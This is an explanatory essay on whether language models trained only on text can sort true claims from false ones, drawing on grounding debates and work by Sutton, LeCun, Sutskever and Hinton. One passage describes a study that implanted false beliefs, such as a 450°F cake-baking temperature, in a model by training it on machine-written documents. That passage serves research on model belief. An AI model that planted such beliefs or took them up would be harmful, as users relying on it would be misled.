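# Language models without direct experience: whether reasoning over conflicting sources yields accurate beliefs

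## What a language model knows and the ways text can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from documents that people wrote, which contain many claims that are false, are out of date or contradict one another. Researchers disagree about how well a model can sort the true claims from the false ones without seeing, measuring or handling anything itself.

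### From next words to beliefs

The first and largest stage of a model's training is pretraining. Developers run the model over a vast collection of documents, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that the words that actually come next get a higher probability. Shanahan (2022) gives three examples in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". After a sentence about the destruction of the ring in Tolkien's novels, it continues with Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire. These are a historical fact, a line of verse and an event in a story, but the training procedure scores all three by how well the prediction matched the text.

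Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that score, the loss, as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

where x is a piece of text from the training documents, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E takes the average. Lower is better. Suppose 90 of every 100 documents that mention a certain treaty date it to 1712 and the other 10 to 1713, and nothing in the surrounding text separates the two groups. A model that puts probability q on 1712 then has an average loss of −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.9, where it comes to about 0.33. A model with q = 0.99 does worse, at about 0.47, even if 1712 is the right year. And if 1713 is right, the best score still goes to the model that gives the right year one chance in ten. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

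Learning to predict text can still produce something like knowledge. The Moon landing turns up in obituaries, quiz books, timelines and arguments about the space budget, and storing one fact that helps with all of them takes less room than storing a separate habit for each. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept that a representation of the world may be the most efficient way to learn the text, but add that a simpler, inaccurate representation might work just as well.

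Researchers disagree about whether a language model's internal states count as beliefs. Shanahan distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, because a belief is defective simply if it is false, while the model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. They think later training can change this. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for.

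To study a language model's errors, it is enough to define a belief as a claim that the model treats as true across differently worded questions and in its further reasoning. This definition does not imply that the model is conscious. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for such beliefs by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 machine-written documents set in a world where the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). To test it, the researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked whether the answers relied on the false temperature. They also had a second model argue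 against the claim for four turns. Most of the implanted claims passed both kinds of test. When the researchers instead put a claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide further evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, one number inferred for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the answers to requests the researchers had held back, with ranking accuracy mostly between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower. The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns, and it measures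 whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about every patient.

### Why good prediction can repeat a falsehood

A model that predicts text well will produce a falsehood if that is what people usually write after a given question. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions written to provoke them. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest explained what a mirror is.

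That pattern was specific to its time. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four chat models on 50 popular myths, including the claim that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. The models accepted between 8 and 24 per cent of the myths, compared with human figures of 51 and 63 per cent. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite for autism, with an error rate of 44.8 per cent for three models and 36.2 per cent for 178 people in Spain. Its figures are hard to trust because, item by item, people agreed with the myths about 22 per cent of the time and failed to agree with the true statements about 28 per cent of the time, and no average of those two rates comes to 36 per cent.

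Current models repeat far fewer popular myths than they would if they only imitated their training text, but the reason is less clear. Kalai and colleagues credit the stages after pretraining with reducing common misconceptions, which would mean that human raters were partly responsible. Koopman and Zuccon point out that the training text may have contained more debunkings than endorsements, and developers seldom disclose that text. The models still retained the false versions. When the researchers had a model write a passage supporting each myth and then supplied that passage with the question, acceptance rose to 65 per cent for one model and 51 per cent for another.

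### Consistent, faithful, accurate

The baking example separates three properties that are easy to run together.

A set of claims is consistent if it contains no contradiction. A model that holds that cakes bake at 450°F, sets the smart oven to 450°F and budgets for the wear that 450°F causes is consistent and wrong throughout. (Coherence asks for more, namely that the claims support or predict one another, and philosophers have proposed several ways to measure it.)

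An answer is faithful if it matches its sources. If a model reads 450°F in a leaflet and reports 450°F, its answer is faithful to the leaflet.

Accuracy is the share of claims that are true. A model that answers 350°F when given the same leaflet is accurate on that point but unfaithful to its source.

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) puts the last two in symbols. V₀ assigns 1 to every state of affairs that obtains and 0 to the rest, and V̂₀ is the assignment that the model's evidence supports. A faithful model produces only sentences with V̂₀ = 1, and it is also factual if V̂₀ = V₀. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap between faithful and factual can be. Models had to answer questions from documents that disagreed. When the documents included plausible misinformation,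 the evidence supported 89.9 per cent of what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, and 38.6 per cent of its answers were right.

Of the three properties, only accuracy requires observing the world, which a model that only reads text cannot do. Such a model is a limiting case. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a range of systems that starts with the bare next-word predictor, continues through chat systems and systems that accept images, fetch web pages or run code, and ends with robots that can walk over and see whether a pot is full of water. The leading models of late 2026 fall between these extremes, since they accept images, search the web and run programs. A web search mostly adds more text by more authors, while a photograph or the output of a program is closer to direct experience, meaning input that the world causes without a human description in between.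 The text-only case is still worth studying because many claims, such as those about the distant past, reach even the best-equipped system only as text.

### Five kinds of factual error

Documents go wrong in different ways, and the chance of noticing depends on which way.

Scattered errors differ from source to source, so no single false answer gathers support. Mistaken dates are typical. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used a language-model system to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia and checked the hits by hand. This confirmed contradictions for 23 facts, or at least 3.3 per cent of the sample. In a separate collection of 331 contradictory facts, more than half of the conflicts concerned numbers. Off-by-one errors, often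 in a date or a year, accounted for 23 per cent of all the conflicts. In another case, a French nobleman became a duke in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

A shared error is a false claim or rule repeated in many sources. The popular myths are shared errors, and the baking experiment is a laboratory version of one. Repetition makes a shared error look like a well-documented fact. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) found that small models trained on contradictory mathematics did not filter out coherent false rules.

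An isolated claim is one that no other text confirms, contradicts or makes more or less likely, such as an obscure person's birthday in a single obituary. If the obituary has the wrong day, no other text in the collection can help reveal the error. Even if the day is correct, the model may not retain it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on errors for facts like these, which follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result. Apart from small correction terms, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of them that occurs exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays occur once, the model should be expected to answer falsely on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The proof assumes that the training documents contain no mistakes, so models trained on real text should do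 worse.

Other claims conflict with a well-supported regularity. The rules of multiplication, which countless texts support, give 152,643 for 1241 × 123, so they refute a page that gives 14,812 (an answer GPT-3 once gave) even if no other page mentions that product. Strong regularities also resist training on false documents. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but still identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. This check is only as reliable as the regularity, however. A true report of an exception looks just like an error, and a false rule with enough support will count against true claims.

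Finally, some claims were true when written but have since gone out of date. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and found pages giving 35, 37 and 38. Across 458 queries, outdated information caused conflicts in 62 cases and misinformation in only 5. These counts are weak evidence about text in general, because the researchers drew many queries from sets of fast-changing questions and search engines rank misleading pages lower. Outdated claims still need to be treated separately from misinformation, because whoever wrote an outdated page may have been reliable.

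These kinds of error can overlap, as when an old population figure repeated on hundreds of pages is both outdated and shared. Contradictions are also not always obvious. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models of the 2025 generation did best on conflicts over time, with a top score of 68.0 per cent correct, and worst on conflicts within a chain of reasoning, with a top score of 44.3 per cent.

### A bridge with three opening dates

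In an invented example, a guidebook dates a bridge's opening to 1930, a parish newsletter to 1931 and a list of local monuments to 1932. In a memoir that gives no year, a shopkeeper recalls crossing the bridge on its opening day to reach the regional exhibition, which began that morning. Dozens of catalogues, posters and newspaper reports, most of which don't mention the bridge, date the start of the exhibition to May 1931. Real texts often link one event's date to another event in this way. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for matching a model's output to its training documents, includes a sentence that dates Seattle's Space Needle by the 1962 World Fair.

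Counting the stated years gives 1930, 1931 and 1932 one vote each. To see what the memoir adds, suppose that ten years are equally likely at the start, that each author is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that a mistaken author is equally likely to give any of the nine other years. Each report then multiplies the odds of its year against any other year by 0.7 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 9) = 21. After three reports, 1930, 1931 and 1932 each have a probability of 0.30, and the other seven years share 0.10. If the date of the exhibition is certain, the memoir amounts to a fourth report for 1931 and raises the probability of that year to 0.90.

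Now suppose the first three authors all give 1932 because each copied it from the same misprinted plaque. A reader who treats their reports as independent given the true year gives 1932 a probability above 0.99 and dismisses the memoir. If the reader notices the copying and counts the three as one report, 1932 and 1931 each get a probability of 0.42, so the reader has reason to doubt the plaque but not enough evidence to correct it.

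| Kind of error | In the bridge documents | Can a careful reader catch it from the documents alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Three authors give three different years | Yes, with the help of the memoir |
| Shared | Every author copies 1932 from one plaque | Only if some uncopied text points elsewhere, and then perhaps only as a doubt |
| Isolated | The guidebook alone names a baker as the first person across, wrongly | No |
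| Conflict with a regularity | A pamphlet has the opening on Tuesday, 9 May 1931, which was a Saturday | Yes, though the calendar does not show whether the weekday or the date is wrong |
| Out of date | A page from 1935 calls the bridge the longest in the county, and a longer one opened in 1968 | Yes, if the page has a date and someone wrote about the newer bridge |

In the first version of the story, the reader settles on 1931 without visiting the bridge. If the exhibition's printers had all worked from the same wrong date, the reader would have used the same reasoning and reached a wrong year with the same confidence, because every trusted document would have given that year. Can a system that does not perceive the world correct the errors in what it has read? And if it makes its picture of the world consistent, does that picture match reality?

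## The view that a model needs its own contact with the world

The most sceptical answer to both questions is that reading is not enough. On this view, a system that only reads can rearrange what people wrote but cannot check the result against the world, so its conclusions could be consistent and still wrong. Some philosophers and linguists hold this view because they think words learned only from other words mean nothing to the learner. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from the results of its actions, care more about testing, and count a claim as knowledge only if the learner can compare it with what happens.

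### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to other unknown words, never to what any of them means. Harnad calls this difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, a task closer to the one facing a machine that only manipulates symbols.

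Harnad's remedy is to tie a base of simpler words to perception. A learner keeps something like a copy of the shapes horses project onto the eye, learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. The learner can then pick up further words from description alone. Someone who has "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" as a horse with stripes, without having seen one. Harnad directed the argument at programs that combine symbols by explicit rules, and saw neural networks as a candidate for the part that connects names to sensory input. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a neural network whose only input is words.

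Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks how it works when built on the second island. Later, facing an angry bear, the same islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot work out what would help because it has never connected the words "coconut" or "stick" with anything.

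The argument rests on two definitions from Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026). Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form receives only one side of that relation.

The argument also has a mathematical version, by Merrill and colleagues, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises. If every expression in a language has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can reproduce the meanings from people's assertions alone. But the task can become impossible for any computer program when an expression's value can change with context, as with "here" and "the bridge" in English. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how much of English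 a learner could get right.

### Borrowed grounding

Today's chat assistants can give usable advice about bears because many people who met bears wrote about it. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the understanding belongs to those people. But most of what anyone says about electrons or Napoleon depends on other people in the same way. Rhee describes two philosophical accounts that start from this dependence, neither of which requires a speaker to have met the person they are talking about. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's training text is more than strings of characters, because its words have a history of use that leads back to the things they name. Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of a name through such a history, much as a schoolchild who hears "Napoleon" in class can then ask a question about Napoleon.

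David Chalmers goes after the assumption that thinking has to begin with sensing. Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, revives a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in space, seeing nothing and feeling nothing, not even his own limbs. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm his own existence. Others have added that he could do mathematics and logic and form hypotheses about an outside world. Chalmers concludes that a system without senses could think and understand in general, though not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. (How much text-only models do know about colour, touch and space is a matter for measurement.)

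The floating man can form a hypothesis about the outside world but cannot find out whether it is true. A language model also lacks direct experience, but it is better placed than he is because it can draw on a very large body of text.

"Grounding" is a connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. There are several kinds, which the dictionary and octopus examples don't distinguish. Rhee says that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The table applies them to the bridge whose copied opening date of 1932 was wrong.

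| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Would it expose the wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The word and the thing it stands for | No. A person can refer to the right bridge and have the wrong year |
| Sensorimotor | Words and perception or movement | Only for someone who was at the opening. Crossing the bridge today would not help |
| Relational | Words and other words | Sometimes, if other sentences tie the opening to an event with a known date |
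| Communicative | The understanding of two people in conversation | Sometimes, if the other person objects |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | Only if the stored knowledge contains something that conflicts with 1932 |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reference is the central issue, and that it requires more than relations among words but not direct causal contact with the world. According to Rhee, they set two conditions. A system's internal states must carry information about the world through some causal route, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying it. A footprint meets only the first condition, because it carries information about an animal but wasn't selected to do so, whereas people build thermometers to carry information about temperature. For a language model, the causal route can run through human writers. The second condition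 is harder to meet, because pretraining selects internal states for predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues raised the same difficulty about belief and answered that later training can reward truthfulness, which might also work as an answer here.

More recent work tends to accept that models have a connection to the world, but a second-hand one. Rhee calls any reference a model has derivative, because people's dealings with the world leave patterns in language and training turns those patterns into numbers. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a shared codebook. Text contains the entry numbers and the relations among them, while the contents, such as what a car looks like, are in the people who use the book. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by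 using content that people have already grounded.

Their formal definitions show what borrowing does to errors. Let h be a situation in which a person has a question. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable documents, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model is free of hallucination in that situation if

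P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and it is true if that set includes the actual world, w*. If the model is free of hallucination, any of its propositions that are false at w* were already in P_human(h). Suppose the only records of the bridge are copies of the misprinted plaque, and people consider them reliable. Then the false proposition "the bridge opened in 1932" is in both P_human(h) and the model's set, because the model takes on the error from the human sources it relies on for grounding.

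The human benchmark in this definition also comes from consulting documents. Floridi and colleagues draw a separate arrow from people directly to possible worlds to represent experience, but they leave it out of their account of hallucination. Their well-informed person therefore makes the same mistake as the model after reading the plaque.

### Referring and checking

The octopus story encourages readers to move from the claim that a model's words refer to nothing to the claim that the model cannot check what it says. These claims are separate, because a model's words could refer to things in the world even if the model had no way to check its statements about them.

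Even if Koch is right that every word in a model's answer refers as well as any person's would, the model may still be unable to detect a false claim. In the guidebook's false statement that a baker was the first person across the bridge, the baker's name refers to a real baker and "the bridge" to a real bridge, but nothing else the model has read bears on whether the statement is true. A historian with the same guidebook and no other record of the day would be equally stuck, and nobody would conclude that the historian's words are meaningless. Shanahan makes this argument about checking without taking a position on meaning, objecting that the bare model has "no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured".

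Some checking is also possible without reference. Shanahan points out that logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. A program could therefore flag "Gilfred is not splonky" as a contradiction, but it could not call any of these sentences false, because sentences about nothing are neither true nor false. For the same reason, a model whose words refer to nothing cannot make factual errors. This makes it hard to hold together the strongest forms of two claims, that a model's words refer to nothing and that it makes factual errors because it lacks access to the world. Harnad's account suggests a way to reconcile them, which is that human readers give the model's symbols their meaning, and the sentences are false as those readers understand them. But this concedes that the model's sentences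 refer to the world well enough to be wrong about it.

The dispute about meaning is therefore of little help to someone who wants to know whether a treaty was signed in 1712. The argument about checking has to be judged separately, and its best-known defenders base it on experience rather than on theories of meaning.

### Learning from what happens

Shanahan argues that a system has a belief about the shared world only if it can update that belief appropriately in light of evidence from that world. People who disagree about which country is south of Rwanda can look for themselves, consult a book or ask someone who has been there. A bare language model, by contrast, only continues a text. Shanahan allows that connecting the model to a reliable encyclopedia helps, but he attributes any resulting belief to the larger system that consults the encyclopedia, and he is cautious about using the word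 "belief" even then.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models predict what a person would say and cannot predict what will happen. In his view, a learner that predicts what will happen has a ground truth because it can check its prediction against the outcome, while a learner that has only examples of what people said has no standard for the right thing to say. Patel objected that a model does check its predictions when it predicts the next piece of text and adjusts after a surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should say, not the world's response to it.

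Sutton has the stronger argument about pretraining. In the treaty example, each correction pushed the model towards the proportions in the documents, regardless of which year was right. His account of knowledge is weaker. He told Patel that all knowledge consists of statements about one's own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that this makes it testable. This account fits knowledge of ovens and bicycles much better than knowledge of a treaty, because no agent will ever see the signing. The closest an agent could come is to predict something like "if I open the archive box, I will read 1712", and it could test that prediction only against another document.

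Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, apply the idea to inherited mistakes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They imagine a machine trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. They write that people needed hypotheses, experiments and observations to get past each way of thinking. They also list the quantum mechanics of fifty years ago, which is a strange example because physicists still use it. Without contact with the world, they argue, even a sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

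Silver and Sutton make a similar complaint about human raters. If experts judge a machine's advice before anyone has acted on it, the machine cannot learn that the experts are wrong. Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards", signals that come from the consequences of following the advice. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a cooking assistant from whether the user liked the cake. Slocum and colleagues trained their model to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Raters who shared that belief would approve its recipes, but people who ate the cakes would not.

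Yann LeCun's case starts from how much language leaves out. In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun (2022) argue that language conveys little by itself and works between people because they already share a non-linguistic understanding of their surroundings. In their view, a model has no such understanding, so its knowledge "begins and ends with more words". According to Xie and Alanwar, speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion.

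Part of this case is out of date. Browning and LeCun described systems that had a memory of roughly a paragraph and lost track when a user contradicted an earlier remark. Current models can process far longer texts.

The bandwidth argument also shows more about what a model doesn't know than about what it gets wrong. A text that leaves out the shape of a bridge makes no false claim about it. Omissions affect accuracy mainly by removing possible checks. For example, a photograph taken when the bridge opened might have shown a dated banner that no writer mentioned.

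LeCun's more recent version of the argument concerns action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he defined a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. He said that almost none of the current systems that act on a user's behalf can do this. The criticism is strongest for physical action, since a system that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message does learn the result of its action. Silver and Sutton themselves give this as an early sign of the change they want. LeCun and Sutton also have a commercial interest in the question. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to develop world models, and Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from experience.

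### The argument about error, premise by premise

These positions suggest a short argument that a text-only model cannot find the mistakes in what it has read.

1. The model receives only text.
2. A factual error is a mismatch between a text and the world.
3. To detect a mismatch, one must have access to both sides.
4. So the model cannot detect factual errors.

The first premise is no longer true of the leading systems, which accept images and run programs. Shanahan warns against making too much of images, since a model that answers "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture. The premise is true of a model that receives only text, but it does not follow that the model has no access to the world. What people write can depend on facts in the world, as when posters for the regional exhibition gave May 1931 because the exhibition was due to open then. Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source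 of perceptual signal*, compares text with light, sound and airborne chemicals, which also carry signals to a perceiver from things at a distance. He argues that human writing carries enough information about the world to serve the same purpose, and that recent language models can pick it up, though he does not call them perceivers.

The comparison is useful, but text about the bridge, unlike light from it, passes through people who might misremember, lie or copy a plaque. Someone who doubts their eyes can also walk round and look from the other side, while a model in pretraining can't choose its documents. Both differences are reasons to expect more errors in text, including repeated ones, but the text is still connected to the bridge.

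The second premise is a good definition, but it does not specify how errors can be found. A text that is wrong about the world often contradicts other texts, so comparing them can reveal the error.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If "access" means seeing the thing oneself, the premise rules out far too much. Few people have inspected a birth register or measured the distance to the Moon, yet people often correct one another about birthdays and astronomy. Of the five ways Shanahan himself lists to find out whether a sentence is true, only looking and listening involves direct observation. The others are consulting a website or a book, asking someone knowledgeable, thinking it through, and arguing it out with others.

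If "access" means having evidence that depends on how the world is, the premise is plausible, but a reader can have such evidence. In the bridge example, each of the three authors is right with probability 0.7, and there are nine wrong years to choose from. If they work independently, at least one errs with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The error goes unnoticed only if all three give the same wrong year, which has probability 0.3 × (0.3 ÷ 9)² ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 2,000 of the cases that contain an error. If two authors copy the first, every error goes unnoticed. A model cannot tell from a disagreement which author is wrong, but it can tell that at least one is, and the argument was that it could not detect errors at all.

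Defenders of the view can reasonably reply to this appeal to testimony that people learn from experience before they rely on books. A child learns that adults can be wrong by catching their mistakes, then applies that lesson to subjects where no check is possible. Harnad's decipherers also bring experience of the world to the unknown script. Sutton grants in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that learning from others is "extremely important", but told Patel that it is a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. A model that has never checked anything has to judge each text by other texts. Whether agreement among texts can supply a starting point for trust is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how independent the texts are.

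The argument for direct contact is most convincing for errors that all the sources share. If every document from some period explains disease by bad air, comparing the documents will tend to confirm it. Silver and Sutton are right that somebody had to observe something new, but their examples do not show that the reasoner had to be the observer. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein used astronomers' published results to show that general relativity accounts for the difference. Someone who reasons from published results still depends on others having made and recorded the right measurement, whereas an agent that can act can ask for a missing one.

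AlphaProof, a mathematics program that Silver and Sutton cite, shows that a model's claims can be checked against something outside the model without the use of senses. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more while a proof-checking system tested its steps. This took it well beyond the human examples, though it never observed the physical world. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a different case, because the empirical world has to be learned from consequences.

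The same is true of an empirical claim, such as the baking temperature for a cake. If a model has read only that cakes bake at 450°F, nothing in its documents will correct the figure, but a single burnt cake would. Silver and Sutton count a user's report on the cake as grounded feedback, though that report may reach the model as a sentence. The report is not direct experience as defined here, because the model receives a person's description of the cake. It is still an outside check, because its content depends on how the cake turned out and not on the leaflet that gave the temperature.

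Sutton objects that current models' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use them. In his description, developers make sure the knowledge is correct and then freeze it. A user who reports a burnt cake can change the model's next answer in that conversation, but the next user will get the same 450°F answer unless the developers train on the report. Some developers already do something similar. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose makers collect data from many users and update its autocomplete model in batches.

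## The view that reasoning over text is enough

A model that has never read about the burnt cake has still read a lot about ovens, sugar and eggs. By combining what it has read, it might work out that 450°F is too hot. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, argues that learning to predict text already gives a model a picture of the world that produced the text. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that a model can then correct this picture by reasoning.

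### Text as a projection of the world

Sutskever made his argument at a conference in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Miessler (2026) quotes the main passage in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*. Sutskever called the text used in training "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses the statistical correlations in it very well has to learn some representation of the process that produced it, even though training seems only to pick up the correlations.

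Hinton defends the same idea in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk. He argues that a table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but helps little in predicting the first word of an answer to a question, because a good guess requires understanding the question.

The treaty example shows that a model can learn to predict conflicting sources without learning which is right. The lowest loss a model could reach in that example was 0.33. Now suppose that the ten documents giving 1713 all cite one encyclopedia. A model that learns this can predict the year almost perfectly, so its loss falls towards zero. It has learned something about how the documents came to be written, but it has no reason yet to prefer either year, because the citation would predict the text just as well if the encyclopedia were right and the other ninety documents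 wrong.

The true date helps with prediction only if the signing left other traces in the text. Letters from late 1712 might discuss the treaty's terms, and a toll it abolished might be missing from that winter's accounts. A model that settles on 1712 can predict such traces a little better. A false date can help in the same way once people act on it, for instance if a town holds the treaty's bicentenary in 1913.

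A model can also have learned more than its default writing shows. Patel suggested to Sutskever in 2023 that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. He said that even if no such person exists, a good enough model could extrapolate from the ordinary people it has learned about, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

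A model that has read both careful and careless historians might learn how their answers differ and extrapolate to an even more careful one. A model that imitates the treaty documents as closely as possible gives 1713 one time in ten, but the same model might give 1712 every time if asked to answer as an exceptionally careful historian. This method only works if careful and careless sources differ. If careful and careless bakers all write 450°F, the model will also write 450°F when asked to answer as a perfect baker.

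Sutskever has since become more doubtful about how well models learn from text. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that pretraining data is like "the whole world as projected by people onto text", which means a model's information about the world comes through people, along with their mistakes. He also said that models generalise much worse than people do, and that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data, knows far less but knows it more deeply. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program, only for it to introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when told about the second.

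### Learning from one's own contradictions

Hinton's argument starts where Sutskever's ends, with a model that has already learned many beliefs from text. In StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* (February 2026), he described a model that reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion, then notices that it doesn't believe the conclusion, so something must be wrong. He said that a system that is bothered by such inconsistencies can improve by revising its beliefs, and that for this "you don't need any more external data".

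He wrote that the model can change its belief about the conclusion, its belief about the premises, or the way it reasons. Suppose a model believes the misprinted plaque, which dates the bridge to 1932. It also believes the shopkeeper's story that the bridge opened with the regional exhibition, and it knows that the exhibition opened in May 1931. The last two beliefs imply that the bridge opened in May 1931.

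| What the model revises | In the bridge example |
|---|---|
| The conclusion | It accepts May 1931 and gives up 1932 |
| A premise | It decides that the shopkeeper confused two occasions, or that the exhibition opened in 1932 |
| The way it reasons | It had taken "opening day" to mean the first opening, and now allows for bridges that close for repairs and reopen |

Revising how the model reasons could help the most, because a better rule for interpreting "opening day" would also improve its beliefs about other bridges.

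Probabilities make the choice sharper. Let A be the claim that the bridge and the exhibition opened on the same day, B that the exhibition opened in May 1931, and C that the bridge opened in May 1931. Because A and B together imply C, consistent probabilities must satisfy

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

If A and B together imply C, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 to A and 0.95 to B must assign at least 0.85 to C. If it assigns C only 0.1, its beliefs are inconsistent. It could fix this by raising C to 0.85, lowering A to 0.15, or lowering A to 0.5 and B to 0.6. Consistency requires changing at least one of the three probabilities, but doesn't determine which.

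Hinton doesn't explain how a model should choose. In this case it could check how well the rest of its reading supports each belief. B has by far the most support. If the model keeps B, the remaining conflict is between the shopkeeper's memory and the plaque, which gives it a reason to doubt 1932 but not to replace it with another year. Experiments can partly answer whether such revisions usually make a model's beliefs more accurate, and researchers have trained models to be more consistent in order to find out.

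### What settles a game of Go

Hinton supports his argument by comparing language models to AlphaGo. Early neural networks for Go learned to copy experts' moves, and he says a program trained this way will never get much better than the experts. Later versions played against themselves and became far stronger than any person. He thinks language models that predict human text are still at the copying stage, and that reasoning about their own beliefs could take them past it. He told StarTalk that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had discussed the idea a few years earlier, and that he believed Google's Gemini was already starting to work this way.

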